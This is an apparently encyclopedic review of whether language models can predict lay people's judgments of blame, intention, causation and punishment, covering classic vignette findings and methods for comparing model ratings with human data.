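# Language models as predictors of lay judgments of blame and culpability

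## How people judge blame, and what a model is asked to predict

A lay judgment is a judgment by someone without legal training, such as a survey participant or a juror. Psychologists have spent decades collecting lay judgments about wrongdoing: whether a person acted intentionally, whether they caused the harm, how much blame they deserve and how severely they should be punished. Studies usually ask participants to rate vignettes, which are short written scenarios, and vary one or more details between versions. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given the same vignettes to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and compared their answers with the human ones. If LLMs can predict the human answers, a psychologist planning a study or a trial lawyer could use them to estimate how ordinary people would see a case without recruiting any participants.

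Lay judgments of blame matter to criminal law because legal systems with juries let lay people make some of their central decisions, and because legal categories resemble everyday ones. Both concern culpability, which is how far a person deserves blame or punishment for an act, given what they did, knew and intended. But the resemblance is loose, and when people talk about "fault" they combine several distinct judgments.

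### From a bad event to a judgment of blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, distinguish these judgments by setting out the order in which people need information. Their path model begins when someone notices an event that violates a norm, such as a scratch on a car door. The observer then considers whether a person or group caused it. If nobody did, the observer may be angry or sad but has no one to blame. If somebody did, the observer considers whether they did it intentionally. If the act was intentional, blame depends on the agent's reasons. People assign little blame for hurting an attacker in self-defence and a great deal for hurting someone for money. If the event was unintentional, the observer considers whether the agent should have prevented it and whether the agent could have, which includes both foreseeing it and being physically able to stop it. On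 this account, people blame someone for an accident only if they think, or take for granted, that the person both should and could have prevented it.

Malle's laboratory tested this order by having participants read about norm violations and ask questions before deciding who or what was to blame. When participants knew only that something bad had happened, they mostly asked about causes. When told that an agent had caused it, they asked about intention, and when told that the act was intentional, they asked about reasons. A similar order appeared when the experimenters offered pieces of information and allowed two seconds to accept or refuse each one. In another experiment, people read a line such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most readers take to describe an accident, and rated Eric's blame before learning one more fact. They revised their ratings more slowly when the fact was Eric's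 reason for doing it, which moves the case to the intentional branch, than when it concerned whether he could have prevented the injury. The order is only a default, and people who hear of a school shooting infer cause, intention and the lack of any justification all at once.

Malle and colleagues leave the word "responsibility" out of the path model because earlier researchers had used it for causation, foreknowledge, intention, obligation and sometimes blame itself. A person who deliberately breaks a rule for a good reason is responsible for the act but not to blame for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* distinguishes other senses, including responsibility as a virtue (a responsible child) and as a role. Researchers who keep the word therefore need to define it. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues,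 2026) uses it for how far an agent is accountable for an event, given the agent's causal part in it, control over it and any coercion. The paper reserves blame for the further judgment that the agent deserves moral criticism after excuses and justifications are taken into account. A survey of responsibility and a survey of blame therefore collect different data, even if their vignettes are identical.

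Punishment goes further than blame. Brink and Nelkin (2024) point out that blaming someone can be inappropriate even when they are blameworthy, for instance when the critic is guilty of the same thing or when criticism would do more harm than good. Similarly, a person can deserve punishment without receiving it.

Each of these judgments has a rough counterpart in a criminal case. Where an offence includes a harmful result, the prosecution must prove that the defendant's conduct caused it. It must also prove the mens rea, the mental state a crime requires, such as intention, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. The law draws finer distinctions here than the path model, which has a single fork. Under the US Model Penal Code, a template that many states have drawn on, a person who is aware of a substantial risk and ignores it is reckless, while a person who should have been aware of the risk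 but was not is negligent. Reasons matter in defences, most clearly self-defence, and obligation and capacity matter in the law of negligence. The verdict reduces all of this to guilty or not guilty on each charge. How much punishment the defendant deserves is considered at sentencing, which a judge decides in most places. Jurors are never asked to rate the defendant's blame from 1 to 7, so linking blame ratings to verdicts requires separate evidence.

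### Side effects, bad luck and broken rules

Human judgments do not always follow this sequence. Three departures from it have become standard tests for language models, and all three depend on small changes to a vignette.

People call a foreseen side effect intentional more often when it is harmful than when it is helpful, a pattern psychologists call the side-effect effect or the Knobe effect. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) presented 78 people in a Manhattan park with a story about the chairman of a company. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants as much profit as he can get. The program goes ahead and the environment suffers. About half the participants read a version that differed only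 in replacing "harm" with "help". Of those who read about harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read about help said he had not helped it intentionally. In a second story, a lieutenant knowingly sends soldiers into or out of the line of fire, and 77% of participants called the harmful effect intentional, compared with 30% for the helpful one.

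The chairman's foresight and indifference are the same in both versions. If intention were purely a fact about his mind, which observers establish first and then use to decide on blame, it should make no difference whether the side effect was good or bad. Scholars disagree about whether the respondents were making a mistake. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action in folk psychology*, argued that considerations of good and bad play a part in the ordinary concept of intentional action, in which case the respondents were using the word correctly. *Blaming Mindreaders* describes a rival "blame-first" account, in which people settle moral responsibility before they ascribe intention and the first judgment can influence the second, which looks much more like bias. McGuire (2014) holds that the effect is an artifact of how people use these concepts in hypothetical thought experiments, and perhaps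 only there. The dispute is still open, so reproducing Knobe's percentages is not by itself evidence of either good sense or a defect in a language model.

The second departure is the outcome effect, in which people judge the same conduct more harshly when, through bad luck, it ends badly. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) illustrates it with two friends, Hal and Peter, who drink together, drive home drunk and skid on the same icy roads. Hal hits a tree, and Peter hits a girl playing in the snow. In Massachusetts, as Cushman described the law, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter between two and a half and fifteen years in prison. In an article on a similar pair of drivers, Nautilus reported that people typically think the driver who hits someone is more blameworthy, even though both made the same decision.

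Hal and Peter are an illustration, and the measurements come from less dramatic stories. In one of Cushman's stories, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class while her partner holds the metal. Cushman independently varied whether Jenny believes the heat will burn her partner, whether she wants it to, and whether it does. The outcome explained 3% of the variation in how wrong people called the behaviour and 22% of the variation in how much blame they assigned. Jenny's belief explained the most in both cases, at 62% and 50%. Bad luck therefore increases blame, but people still judge mainly by the agent's state of mind.

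Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, found that the effect of outcome on blame and punishment depends heavily on how the experimenter puts the question. In their vignette, a mother leaves her two-year-old beside a filling bath for five minutes to answer the phone. She returns to find him drowned in one version and standing where she left him in the other. Participants who read only one version gave the unlucky mother more blame, with an effect size of 0.39, and more punishment, with an effect size of 0.79 (Cohen's d, the difference between the two conditions' means divided by the standard deviation of the answers). When participants read both versions side by side, 87% blamed the two mothers equally and 64% gave them equal punishment. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, reported that the order in which people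 read a pair of drunk-driver cases also shifted their answers, by about as much among professional philosophers as among other people. A researcher who wants to know whether a language model matches "the human answer" therefore has to say which set-up produced that answer. A juror is closer to the participant who reads one version, since the case that ended harmlessly seldom reaches a court.

In Kneer and Machery's study, the outcome affected judgments of wrongness and punishment partly by making the mother seem more negligent. Participants did not think the unlucky mother had known more than the lucky one, but they thought the accident had been more likely (59% on average, against 47%) and agreed more strongly that she should have seen the danger. Malle and colleagues defend inferences of this general kind, because in ordinary life worse outcomes often do follow from greater carelessness.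 But as Kneer and Machery point out, negligence in criminal law depends on the risk at the time the person acted, so an inference from the outcome can be a sensible use of evidence and still be the wrong basis for a finding of negligence. Nobes et al. (2023), using a story about a householder and a suspected intruder, found that a sharp contrast between outcomes also had a strong direct effect on punishment, separate from negligence. In a review in *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) conclude that judgments of wrongness depend on mental states, while judgments of blame and punishment also depend on outcomes. The evidence on punishment fits that summary well, but the evidence on blame is less certain, since blame judgments in the bath experiments were more like wrongness judgments.

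The third departure is that judgments of causation can depend on whether someone broke a rule, though causation might seem the most factual of the judgments. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, used a story in which Suzy and Billy walk into a room at the same moment and a motion detector goes off. Suzy is always allowed in the room, while Billy is allowed in some versions and told to stay out in others. The detector needs two people to set it off in some versions and only one in others. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy had caused it to go off. Pooled over this vignette and three others with the same structure, the average rating when both people's acts were necessary was 5.61 if Billy broke a rule and 3.37 if he did not. When either act would have sufficed, the order reversed, and the average was 3.25 if he broke the rule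 and 4.18 if he did not.

Icard and colleagues explain the reversal by what people imagine. To decide whether something was a cause, people consider how things might have gone otherwise, and they tend to imagine possibilities that are normal or proper. If Billy broke a rule by entering, they imagine him staying out. His absence would have kept a two-person detector silent, so his presence looks decisive. If the detector needs only one person, Suzy would have set it off anyway, so Billy looks superfluous. If Billy was allowed in, people mostly imagine him entering and check whether his entry is enough to guarantee the result. It is enough for the one-person detector, but the two-person detector also requires Suzy.

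The formal version is short. Let *p* be how readily people imagine Billy entering and *q* how readily they imagine Suzy entering. Causal strength is then

(1 − *p*) × necessity + *p* × sufficiency.

When both people are needed, Billy's necessity is 1 and his sufficiency is *q*, so his causal strength is 1 − *p* + *pq*. When either is enough, his necessity is 0 and his sufficiency is 1, so his causal strength is *p*. Suppose *q* is 0.8 and the rule against Billy lowers *p* from 0.9 to 0.2. His causal strength then rises from 0.82 to 0.96 when both people are needed, and falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when either is enough. These values are invented, and only the direction of the change matters. The reversal is hard to explain if people simply want to blame the rule-breaker, because he gets less causal credit when either person is enough. The experiments did not directly test whether people sample imagined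 alternatives in this way. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, later tested another prediction of the same theory, about how two factors' norm violations combine. They found robust support for it, with 1,000 participants for moral norms and 3,000 for norms of proper functioning.

### From the vignette to the jury room

A mock-jury study makes the method more like a trial. Participants, called mock jurors, read a summary or transcript of a case, or watch a filmed re-enactment, and give a verdict with no legal effect. The researchers prepare versions of the case that differ in one respect, such as whether the jury hears of a previous conviction. They randomly assign participants to versions, usually give them some form of the judge's instructions on the law, and collect a verdict from each, often with a rating of confidence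 or of the likelihood of guilt. Some studies then have participants deliberate in groups, though many stop at the individual verdict. If conviction rates differ between versions by more than chance would explain, the changed detail is the likely reason. Real trials don't allow this comparison because courts don't try the same defendant twice with one fact changed.

Mock-jury studies differ from real trials in several ways. Actual jurors are questioned by lawyers, who remove some of them, and those who remain may sit through days or weeks of testimony. They have to reach a verdict together, in most systems unanimously or by a large majority, and a real person bears the consequences. The evidence is also less clear. Cushman could state what Jenny believed, whereas a jury often has to work out a defendant's state of mind from conflicting accounts. Kupfer and colleagues similarly object that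 vignette research in general makes cues to mental states much easier to read than they are in life. A language model whose verdicts match those of mock jurors has matched people in that simplified setting, but the match doesn't show how well the setting represents a real jury.

### What a language model might predict

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It produces an answer by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of mostly human writing, which contains a great deal of blaming and excusing. People then rate or compare the model's answers, and further training makes answers like the well-rated ones more likely. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes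 and colleagues (2023) suggest that training on such feedback should, if anything, make models more human-like. This is somewhat uncertain, because the answer people want from an assistant may differ from the one they would choose on a survey.

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Suppose a model asked whether the chairman acted intentionally gives "yes" a probability of 80% and "no" 20%. At a temperature of 1, it answers "yes" in about 80 of 100 runs. Halving the temperature raises that to about 94, and doubling it lowers it to about 67. Almeida and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.2 because its repeated answers barely varied at the default. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied, but that variety comes from one system's uncertainty rather than from differences in people's lives and opinions.

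A researcher might want a model to predict the average answer, the effect of changing a detail, the spread of answers, or one person's answer. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others, as the bath story shows. In a follow-up experiment, Kneer and Machery's participants gave the unlucky mother an average punishment rating of 4.60 out of 7 and the lucky one 3.15. A model that returned 6.00 and 4.55 would rate both mothers 1.40 points too high but get the effect of the outcome exactly right. If a model returned 3.9 for both, it would be close to the human average across the two versions but miss the effect entirely.

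Human ratings of the unlucky mother had a standard deviation of almost 2 points on a 7-point scale, so many people wanted very little punishment and many wanted a lot. A jury draws about twelve people from that range. A model that gave 4 or 5 on every run would hide this disagreement. It would also distort the effect size, because Cohen's d divides the gap between means by the standard deviation. The human gap of 1.45 points gives a d of 0.76. With a standard deviation of half a point, the same gap would give a d of 2.9. Almeida and colleagues found that models from 2023 tended to exaggerate human effects, partly for this reason.

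Predicting one person's answer is a different problem because it requires information about that person. When participants saw both mothers, 87% blamed them equally. A model that predicted "equally" for everyone would be right 87% of the time without using any information about individuals. But it would be wrong about the other 13%, who may be the only ones of interest to a lawyer deciding which prospective jurors to challenge.

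All four are predictions of judgments, and predicting a judgment differs from making one. A prompt that asks how much punishment this mother deserves calls for a judgment, but a small change in wording, to how much most people would say she deserves, makes it a request for a prediction. A prediction is correct if it matches what people say, whereas a judgment of blame needs supporting reasons. Malle and colleagues treat this as part of what blame is, since anyone who says that a person deserves blame owes an explanation of why. Yu and colleagues state that their benchmark describes human judgments without assuming that those judgments are rational. The judgments came from two psychology experts, so a high score shows agreement with specialists and not necessarily with lay people. The outcome effect shows that the standards for prediction and judgment can require different answers. To predict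 lay ratings of the bath story well, a model has to add punishment when the child drowns, but a judge who thinks that people answer only for what they can control would have to leave that addition out.

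## Running a human experiment on a model and scoring the match

Researchers usually test how well a model predicts lay judgments by comparing its answers with those from a published study whose vignettes, questions and individual participants' ratings are available. If an article reports only averages, researchers can compare them with the model's averages, but they can't see how much participants disagreed or rerun the original statistical tests.

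Almeida and colleagues chose their eight studies for their importance, available data and materials, and ability to separate rival hypotheses, and they concede that the choice was not systematic. In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) instead drew articles at random, ten from each of five psychology and management journals. They replaced any article whose studies could not be run on a text model, such as those that measured bodily responses or had participants interact in groups. Hand-picking makes sense when the question concerns one kind of judgment. But famous effects are also the most likely to appear in a model's training data, so the success rate on a hand-picked set is a poor guide to the next study. Random selection gives a better guide, but only to the kinds of study that remain after the exclusions, which rule out jury deliberation.

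### From a questionnaire to a prompt

A prompt has to contain everything the participant saw. Cui and colleagues' prompts for GPT-4 had four parts: a role (a person invited to take part in an experiment), the scenario, the questions, and a fixed answer format that a program could read. They kept the original wording where they could and adapted 35% of the prompts, for instance by describing a picture in words. GPT-4 reproduced 80% of the main effects when the prompt needed no adapting and 69% when it did. Some prompts were adapted because the study's design was complicated, so the adaptation itself may not have caused the lower rate.

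The role assigned in the prompt determines whether the model is judging or predicting. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as if it were a participant, which follows the human procedure more closely than asking for a forecast. Other researchers ask the model to predict how a described group of people would answer, or what result an experiment will have. Such a forecast is closer to what a trial lawyer wants to know, and asking for one may also make the model less likely to give an assistant's considered opinion instead of the public's.

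Researchers must also choose whether to show the model some human ratings first. *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies* describes a "Turing experiment", a computer procedure that takes in participants' details and the experimental conditions and produces a record of a simulated study. It requires the procedure to be zero-shot, which ordinarily means that the model sees no worked examples. Examples teach a model how people use the scale, such as whether they reserve the lowest rating for murder or also give it to cheating. But part of the match between the model's ratings and people's ratings then comes from the examples, and researchers with no human data cannot provide any.

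The prompt can also ask for a number straight away or for reasoning first. A bare number is closest to what a survey participant gives. If the developer reveals the model's token probabilities, one query is also enough to calculate the mean and standard deviation of the model's answers. For example, if "5" has a probability of 60% and "6" has a probability of 40%, the mean is 5.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Almeida and colleagues could not obtain these probabilities for any of their four models, so they had to sample repeatedly.

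Reasoning first lets the model connect the facts of a complicated vignette before it commits to a rating, but few survey participants write out an argument before answering. Once the model has written that the chairman acted intentionally, its rating is nearly fixed, so repeated answers may vary even less. Wu and Dreher (2026) also point out, in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, that the written reasoning is not a dependable record of how the model arrived at its rating. Many recent models reason before they answer unless a setting prevents it, so even a prompt that asks only for a number may not get an immediate one. Running both formats on a few vignettes shows how much the choice affects the ratings.

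### Conversations, repeated runs and missing answers

A model's answer depends on all the text in the conversation so far, including earlier vignettes and its own earlier ratings, so the conversation has to follow the original study's design. In the bath study, for example, participants who read one version answered differently from those who read both. Starting a fresh conversation for every answer corresponds to reading one version. A researcher who asks about the drowned child and then about the unharmed one in the same conversation should compare the model's answers with those of participants who read both versions.

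When each person in a study rates dozens of vignettes, researchers can give the model all of them in one long conversation per simulated participant or use a separate conversation for each vignette. A long conversation, with the vignettes in a new random order each time, lets earlier ratings influence later ones, as they do for people. Separate conversations remove that influence and make errors easier to trace, but they measure the response to an isolated vignette, which no participant in the original study saw.

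Researchers then repeat the query, because a single answer doesn't show how much the model's answers vary. Cui and colleagues collected one and a half times as many answers as the original study had participants, while other teams collect only ten per vignette. Ten are enough to estimate the average for a model whose answers hardly vary, but too few to describe the shape of a distribution. More runs make the estimate more precise only for that model and prompt. The temperature setting also complicates comparisons between models. Almeida and colleagues found that the same value affects different models differently, and after a few trials they settled on 0.85 for two of the models they compared with GPT-4 and 0.95 for the third.

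Some answers will be unusable. A model may refuse to rate a violent vignette, discuss the ethics without giving a number, choose a value that is not on the scale, or run out of tokens. Almeida and colleagues switched off Gemini Pro's filter for harmful content to get more valid answers. Psychologists report how many participants they excluded and why, and researchers should do the same for a model's answers, with a count for each version of each vignette. If a model refuses in 40 of 100 runs when the child drowns and in none when he survives, the two averages no longer describe comparable sets of runs. Researchers should also report the exact model version. Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, notes that companies can change or retire a model without notice, which may make the study impossible to repeat.

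### Five ways to score the match

Suppose that people and a model have both rated four vignettes on a 7-point scale of blame.

| Vignette | Human mean | Model mean | Error (model minus human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| D | 5 | 7 | +2 |

Correlation, written *r*, measures how closely the two sets of means follow a straight line. With *h* for the human means, *m* for the model's, and a bar for the average of each set,

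*r* = Σ(*h* − *h̄*)(*m* − *m̄*) / √[Σ(*h* − *h̄*)² × Σ(*m* − *m̄*)²].

Correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and here it is exactly 1 because each model mean is twice the human mean, minus 3. It does not depend on the height or slope of the line relating the two sets of means, provided the slope is positive.

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the model's mean and the human mean, ignoring direction, which here is (1 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1 point. Signed error keeps the direction and is (−1 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 0.5, so this model is half a point too harsh on average. Signed errors can cancel. On vignettes A to C alone, the signed error would be zero, although the model is too lenient about A and too harsh about C.

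The remaining measures are for experiments, which test the gap between two versions. People put D 3 points above A and the model puts it 6 points above, so the model doubles the raw gap. Suppose the spread, meaning the standard deviation of the answers to one vignette, is 1.5 for people and 0.4 for the model. The model's repeated answers vary less than people's do, which is called variance compression. Cohen's d is then 3 / 1.5 = 2 for people and 6 / 0.4 = 15 for the model. The effect-size ratio, which divides the model's effect by the human one, is 7.5. A factor of 2 comes from the wider gap and a factor of 3.75 from the narrower spread. A reader can't separate these two errors from the ratio alone or detect either from the correlation alone.

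A model's ratings can also correlate highly with people's without reproducing the difference an experiment was designed to test. Wu and Dreher gave five models a story about a physician who either keeps silent about fraudulent billing or reports it inside the hospital, to an outside authority or to the press. Across these four versions, one small model's ratings of the physician's character correlated with people's at 0.92, but it gave nearly the same rating to the physician who kept silent (4.09) and the one who went to the press (4.08).

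### Near-perfect correlations in moral judgment

A study by Dillion and colleagues (2023) led many psychologists to take simulated participants seriously. As Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) recount in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 moral scenarios from earlier studies, ranging from yelling at a server to harming someone. Its ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.95, and the correlation held up across ages and genders. This was remarkable for a model that nobody had built to predict moral ratings. It also suggested that psychologists could use a model to screen hundreds of draft scenarios in an afternoon.

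Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The correlations were very high, but when the researchers looked at the distance between the ratings, the models clearly differed from people in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good and neutral acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse, and they used little of the scale.

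Published averages from Schröder and colleagues show how both findings can be true. They took 30 of the 464 scenarios and collected new ratings from people and from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The correlation was 0.99, but the mean absolute error works out at 0.9 points, and the model's rating was more extreme than people's in 29 of the 30 scenarios. On average, it rated the bad acts 1.1 points lower than people did and the good acts 0.7 points higher. These differences nearly cancel, so the overall signed error is only −0.15.

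The scenarios make a high correlation easy to achieve. Sixteen of the acts are plainly good, such as rescuing an injured kitten, and fourteen are plainly bad, such as shaking a baby. No human average falls between −1.9 and +2.4. A rule that gave every good act +4 and every bad act −4 would also correlate with the human averages at 0.99, so a model can match that figure just by telling good from bad. Blame research usually compares acts that are all somewhat bad and differ in a detail, so a high correlation across this mixed set gives little assurance that a model would predict people's judgments in those comparisons.

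A researcher can still correct a model's errors if they are regular. In the worked example, adding 3 to each of the model's means and halving the result gives every human mean exactly. Grizzard's result shows that a model's uncorrected rating cannot be treated as the public's, but a corrected rating might still be useful. Whether the correction works for new material depends on why the model matched people in the first place.

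### Answers from memory

Language models are trained on text that includes academic writing. Articles, textbooks and blog posts have retold Knobe's story of the chairman since 2003, often with the percentages from his study. A model asked whether the chairman acted intentionally may therefore be recalling a published result. If so, its match with human answers would not show how it handles an unpublished story, such as the facts of a new trial.

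Researchers can check in several ways whether a model is relying on published results it saw in training. Cui and colleagues asked GPT-4 for specific details of a few of the articles they used, which it could not supply. They also argue that its training data mostly leave out articles behind paywalls. These points are weak reassurance, because a model that cannot recite an article could still have absorbed its main finding from an abstract or a free preprint. Testing the model on experiments that were not public before its training data ended gives better evidence. Researchers can also change a vignette's meaning while keeping nearly all its words. A model that relies on familiar wording will then give the same answer as it did for the original vignette.

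Schröder and colleagues reworded their 30 scenarios, sometimes by altering a single letter. In "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him", for example, "shame" became "shave". They recruited 400 Americans, excluded those who failed an attention check, and randomly assigned the remaining 374 to rate either the original or the reworded set. Four models rated both sets ten times, after receiving some example ratings and the same instructions, which warned that strange behaviours were not mistakes. One was Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that its developers had trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments. They say it can simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

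| Rater | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

When a scenario about a man cutting off a beard was changed so that he was giving a shave, people's rating rose from −2.94 to +0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) and mildly disapproved of one to release rightfully convicted prisoners (−1.35), but GPT-4o-mini rated them almost the same (3.86 and 3.81). The model did better when a man set traps for rats instead of stray cats. Its rating rose from −3.96 to −1.59, though people went from disapproval to approval. In a pair that bears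 directly on culpability, the time that children spent alone in a hot car was reduced from two hours to two seconds. People's ratings rose by about a point and a half and the model's by a quarter of a point.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise by similarity of wording, not meaning, and that psychologists should not use them as participants. Their argument is persuasive for Centaur, which was said to simulate people in any experiment but failed on sentences of fifteen words. Its extra training on human responses gave it no advantage over the Llama model it was built on.

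The wider conclusion needs more care, because part of the fall in correlation would have occurred even for a model that understood every change. After rewording, 28 of the 30 human averages lay between −2 and +2, and ranking mildly odd acts is much harder than telling good acts from bad ones. The small shifts in the last column of the table are better evidence, because they show directly that the models missed changes in meaning that people noticed. But Llama and Centaur shifted more than twice as much as GPT-4o-mini, and after correction for multiple tests, the correlation between each model's ratings before and after rewording was not significantly higher than people's for these two. All four models are also old or small by the standards of 2026. Better models might well stop making errors such as misreading "shave" as "shame", so the result supports running the same test on each new model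 rather than drawing a permanent conclusion about all of them.

Schröder and colleagues also offer an argument meant to apply to future models as well as current ones. Machine learning works reliably on new inputs when they resemble the training data. Psychologists run a study because its set-up is new, so simulation is least dependable for the studies where it would be most useful. This is a reason for suspicion, but only tests on unpublished experiments can show how far a given model's competence extends.

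### Reproducing the effects of an experiment

Most experiments measure how changing a detail affects ratings, rather than how bad an act seems on average. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) proposes a demanding standard for reproducing these effects with a model, which is that its answers should lead to the same conclusions as the human data under the same statistical analysis.

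Cui and colleagues applied a version of that test on a large scale. In the 2024 version of their paper, they reran 154 experiments on GPT-4 and counted an effect as reproduced if it was statistically significant and in the original direction. GPT-4 reproduced 317 of 417 main effects (76%), which are the average differences made by changing one detail. It reproduced only 39 of 83 interactions (47%), in which the effect of one detail depends on another, as the effect of Billy's rule-breaking depended on the type of motion detector. Ignoring significance, GPT-4 got the direction right for 81% of main effects and 62% of interactions, compared with 50% expected by chance. The later version, with 156 experiments, gives ranges of 73% to 81% for main effects and 46% to 63% for interactions. A separate project, *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), found the same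 pattern in media research, reproducing 84 of 111 main effects but only 6 of 22 interactions.

Interactions are also hard to reproduce in studies with people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites the statistician Andrew Gelman's rule of thumb that estimating an interaction takes 16 times the sample needed for a main effect. Small samples can't explain GPT-4's failures to reproduce published interactions, because Cui and colleagues ran enough repetitions to have a 99% chance, on average, of detecting an effect of the original size. Either some of the published interactions were flukes, which a good predictor should miss, or GPT-4 handles combinations of details badly, and the replication can't show which. The second possibility is worrying for judgments of culpability, because the weight people give to a bad outcome or a broken rule often depends on other details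 of the case.

The overall success rate may also overstate the model's performance on blame. Studies of ethics, moral judgment and race were less likely to replicate than the rest. Cui and colleagues suspect that training to avoid offensive answers makes models cautious on these subjects, though they did not test that explanation.

GPT-4 also produced a significant result 72% of the time where the original study had found nothing significant. Some of these may be real effects that the original study was too small to detect. Variance compression could also explain them. Suppose two versions of a vignette differ by a trivial 0.1 points. With 100 people per version and a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.21, so the gap is not significant. With 150 model runs per version and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.046, and the same gap is significant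 because it is more than twice the standard error. When a model gives many nearly identical answers, a quirk in how it reads a sentence can produce a significant result.

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) reported this compression early, in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*. They ran a GPT-3.5 model on studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that had repeated well-known psychology experiments with people. On some questions of politics and moral philosophy, the model gave the same reply across runs almost as uniformly as people answer 2 + 2, which they called the "correct answer" effect. The problem has persisted in later models. Wu and Dreher had each model answer as 200 people with assigned ages and backgrounds for every version of the whistleblower story. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of the physician's sense of duty did not vary at all in two of the four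 versions.

Cui and colleagues report that GPT-4's effects were on average 1.43 times the size of the human ones. This ratio can understate the exaggeration because they had converted every effect to a correlation, which can't exceed 1. In the worked example, the human d of 2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.71 and the model's d of 15 to one of 0.99, so a 7.5-fold exaggeration would appear as a ratio of 1.4. The ratio of correlations is close to the ratio of d values when effects are small, so the true inflation in d depends on how large the original effects were.

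### Forecasting results in advance

The best evidence in favour of models comes from Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Nature* (2026). They collected 70 survey experiments, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Every experiment used a nationally representative sample of Americans and was preregistered, which makes chance findings much less of a concern. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of imaginary respondents, the experimental text and the survey questions, and had it estimate how such people would answer. The predicted effect was the difference between its average estimates for two conditions. An earlier working paper, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects on a slightly different dataset.

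GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human forecasters. Correlations stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted by its training cutoff, so memorization can't explain the result. Open-weight models also did well. On a second collection of 15 megastudies, which each test many treatments at once, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled experts. Bickley adds that averaging the human and model forecasts gave better predictions than either alone.

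Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, had found something similar in a single large study of emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. Such a large difference between one model generation and the next is a further reason to be wary of conclusions drawn from old models, whether favourable or not.

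This is a strong reply to the objection that models only match familiar wording, at least for survey experiments on Americans. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects, by a factor of about two according to Bickley. A psychologist who used its forecasts to choose a sample size would recruit far too few people, because detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many participants.

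Halving every prediction would not work as a general correction, because models do not exaggerate by the same amount on every task. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* reports an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini predicted how often a typical user would click on alternative news headlines. Its predicted effects were 39% of the real ones, so halving them would have increased the error. The model, the prompt and the outcome all differed from those in the *Nature* study, and any of these differences could explain why the effects were underestimated instead of exaggerated. A correction therefore has to come from human data on the same kind of question.

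Rescaling the models' ratings can't correct every mismatch. In the whistleblower study, people thought better of the physician who reported the fraud than of the one who stayed silent, and every model's ratings showed the same preference. People did not think the reporting physician was any more eager to help others (a change of −0.01 on a 6-point scale), but the models' ratings of that motive rose by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. People also suspected the reporting physician of more hostility, by 0.66 points, which the models mostly failed to reproduce. No rescaling would correct the ratings of a single motive while leaving the character ratings unchanged. This may not matter to someone who wants only the character rating, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know which argument about motive would change people's minds.

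Harding and colleagues (2024) argue that, however well a model has done before, a researcher can't be sure of its answer to a new question without collecting human answers, and then no longer needs the model. Schröder and colleagues take up this argument. The problem is less severe when there are many similar questions. A psychologist with 200 draft vignettes could have people rate a random 40, check the model's errors on those, and use it to choose among the other 160. A lawyer with one unusual case has no such sample, and has to decide which published vignettes are similar enough to the case for the model's record on them to be relevant.

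## Predicting judgments of intention and causation

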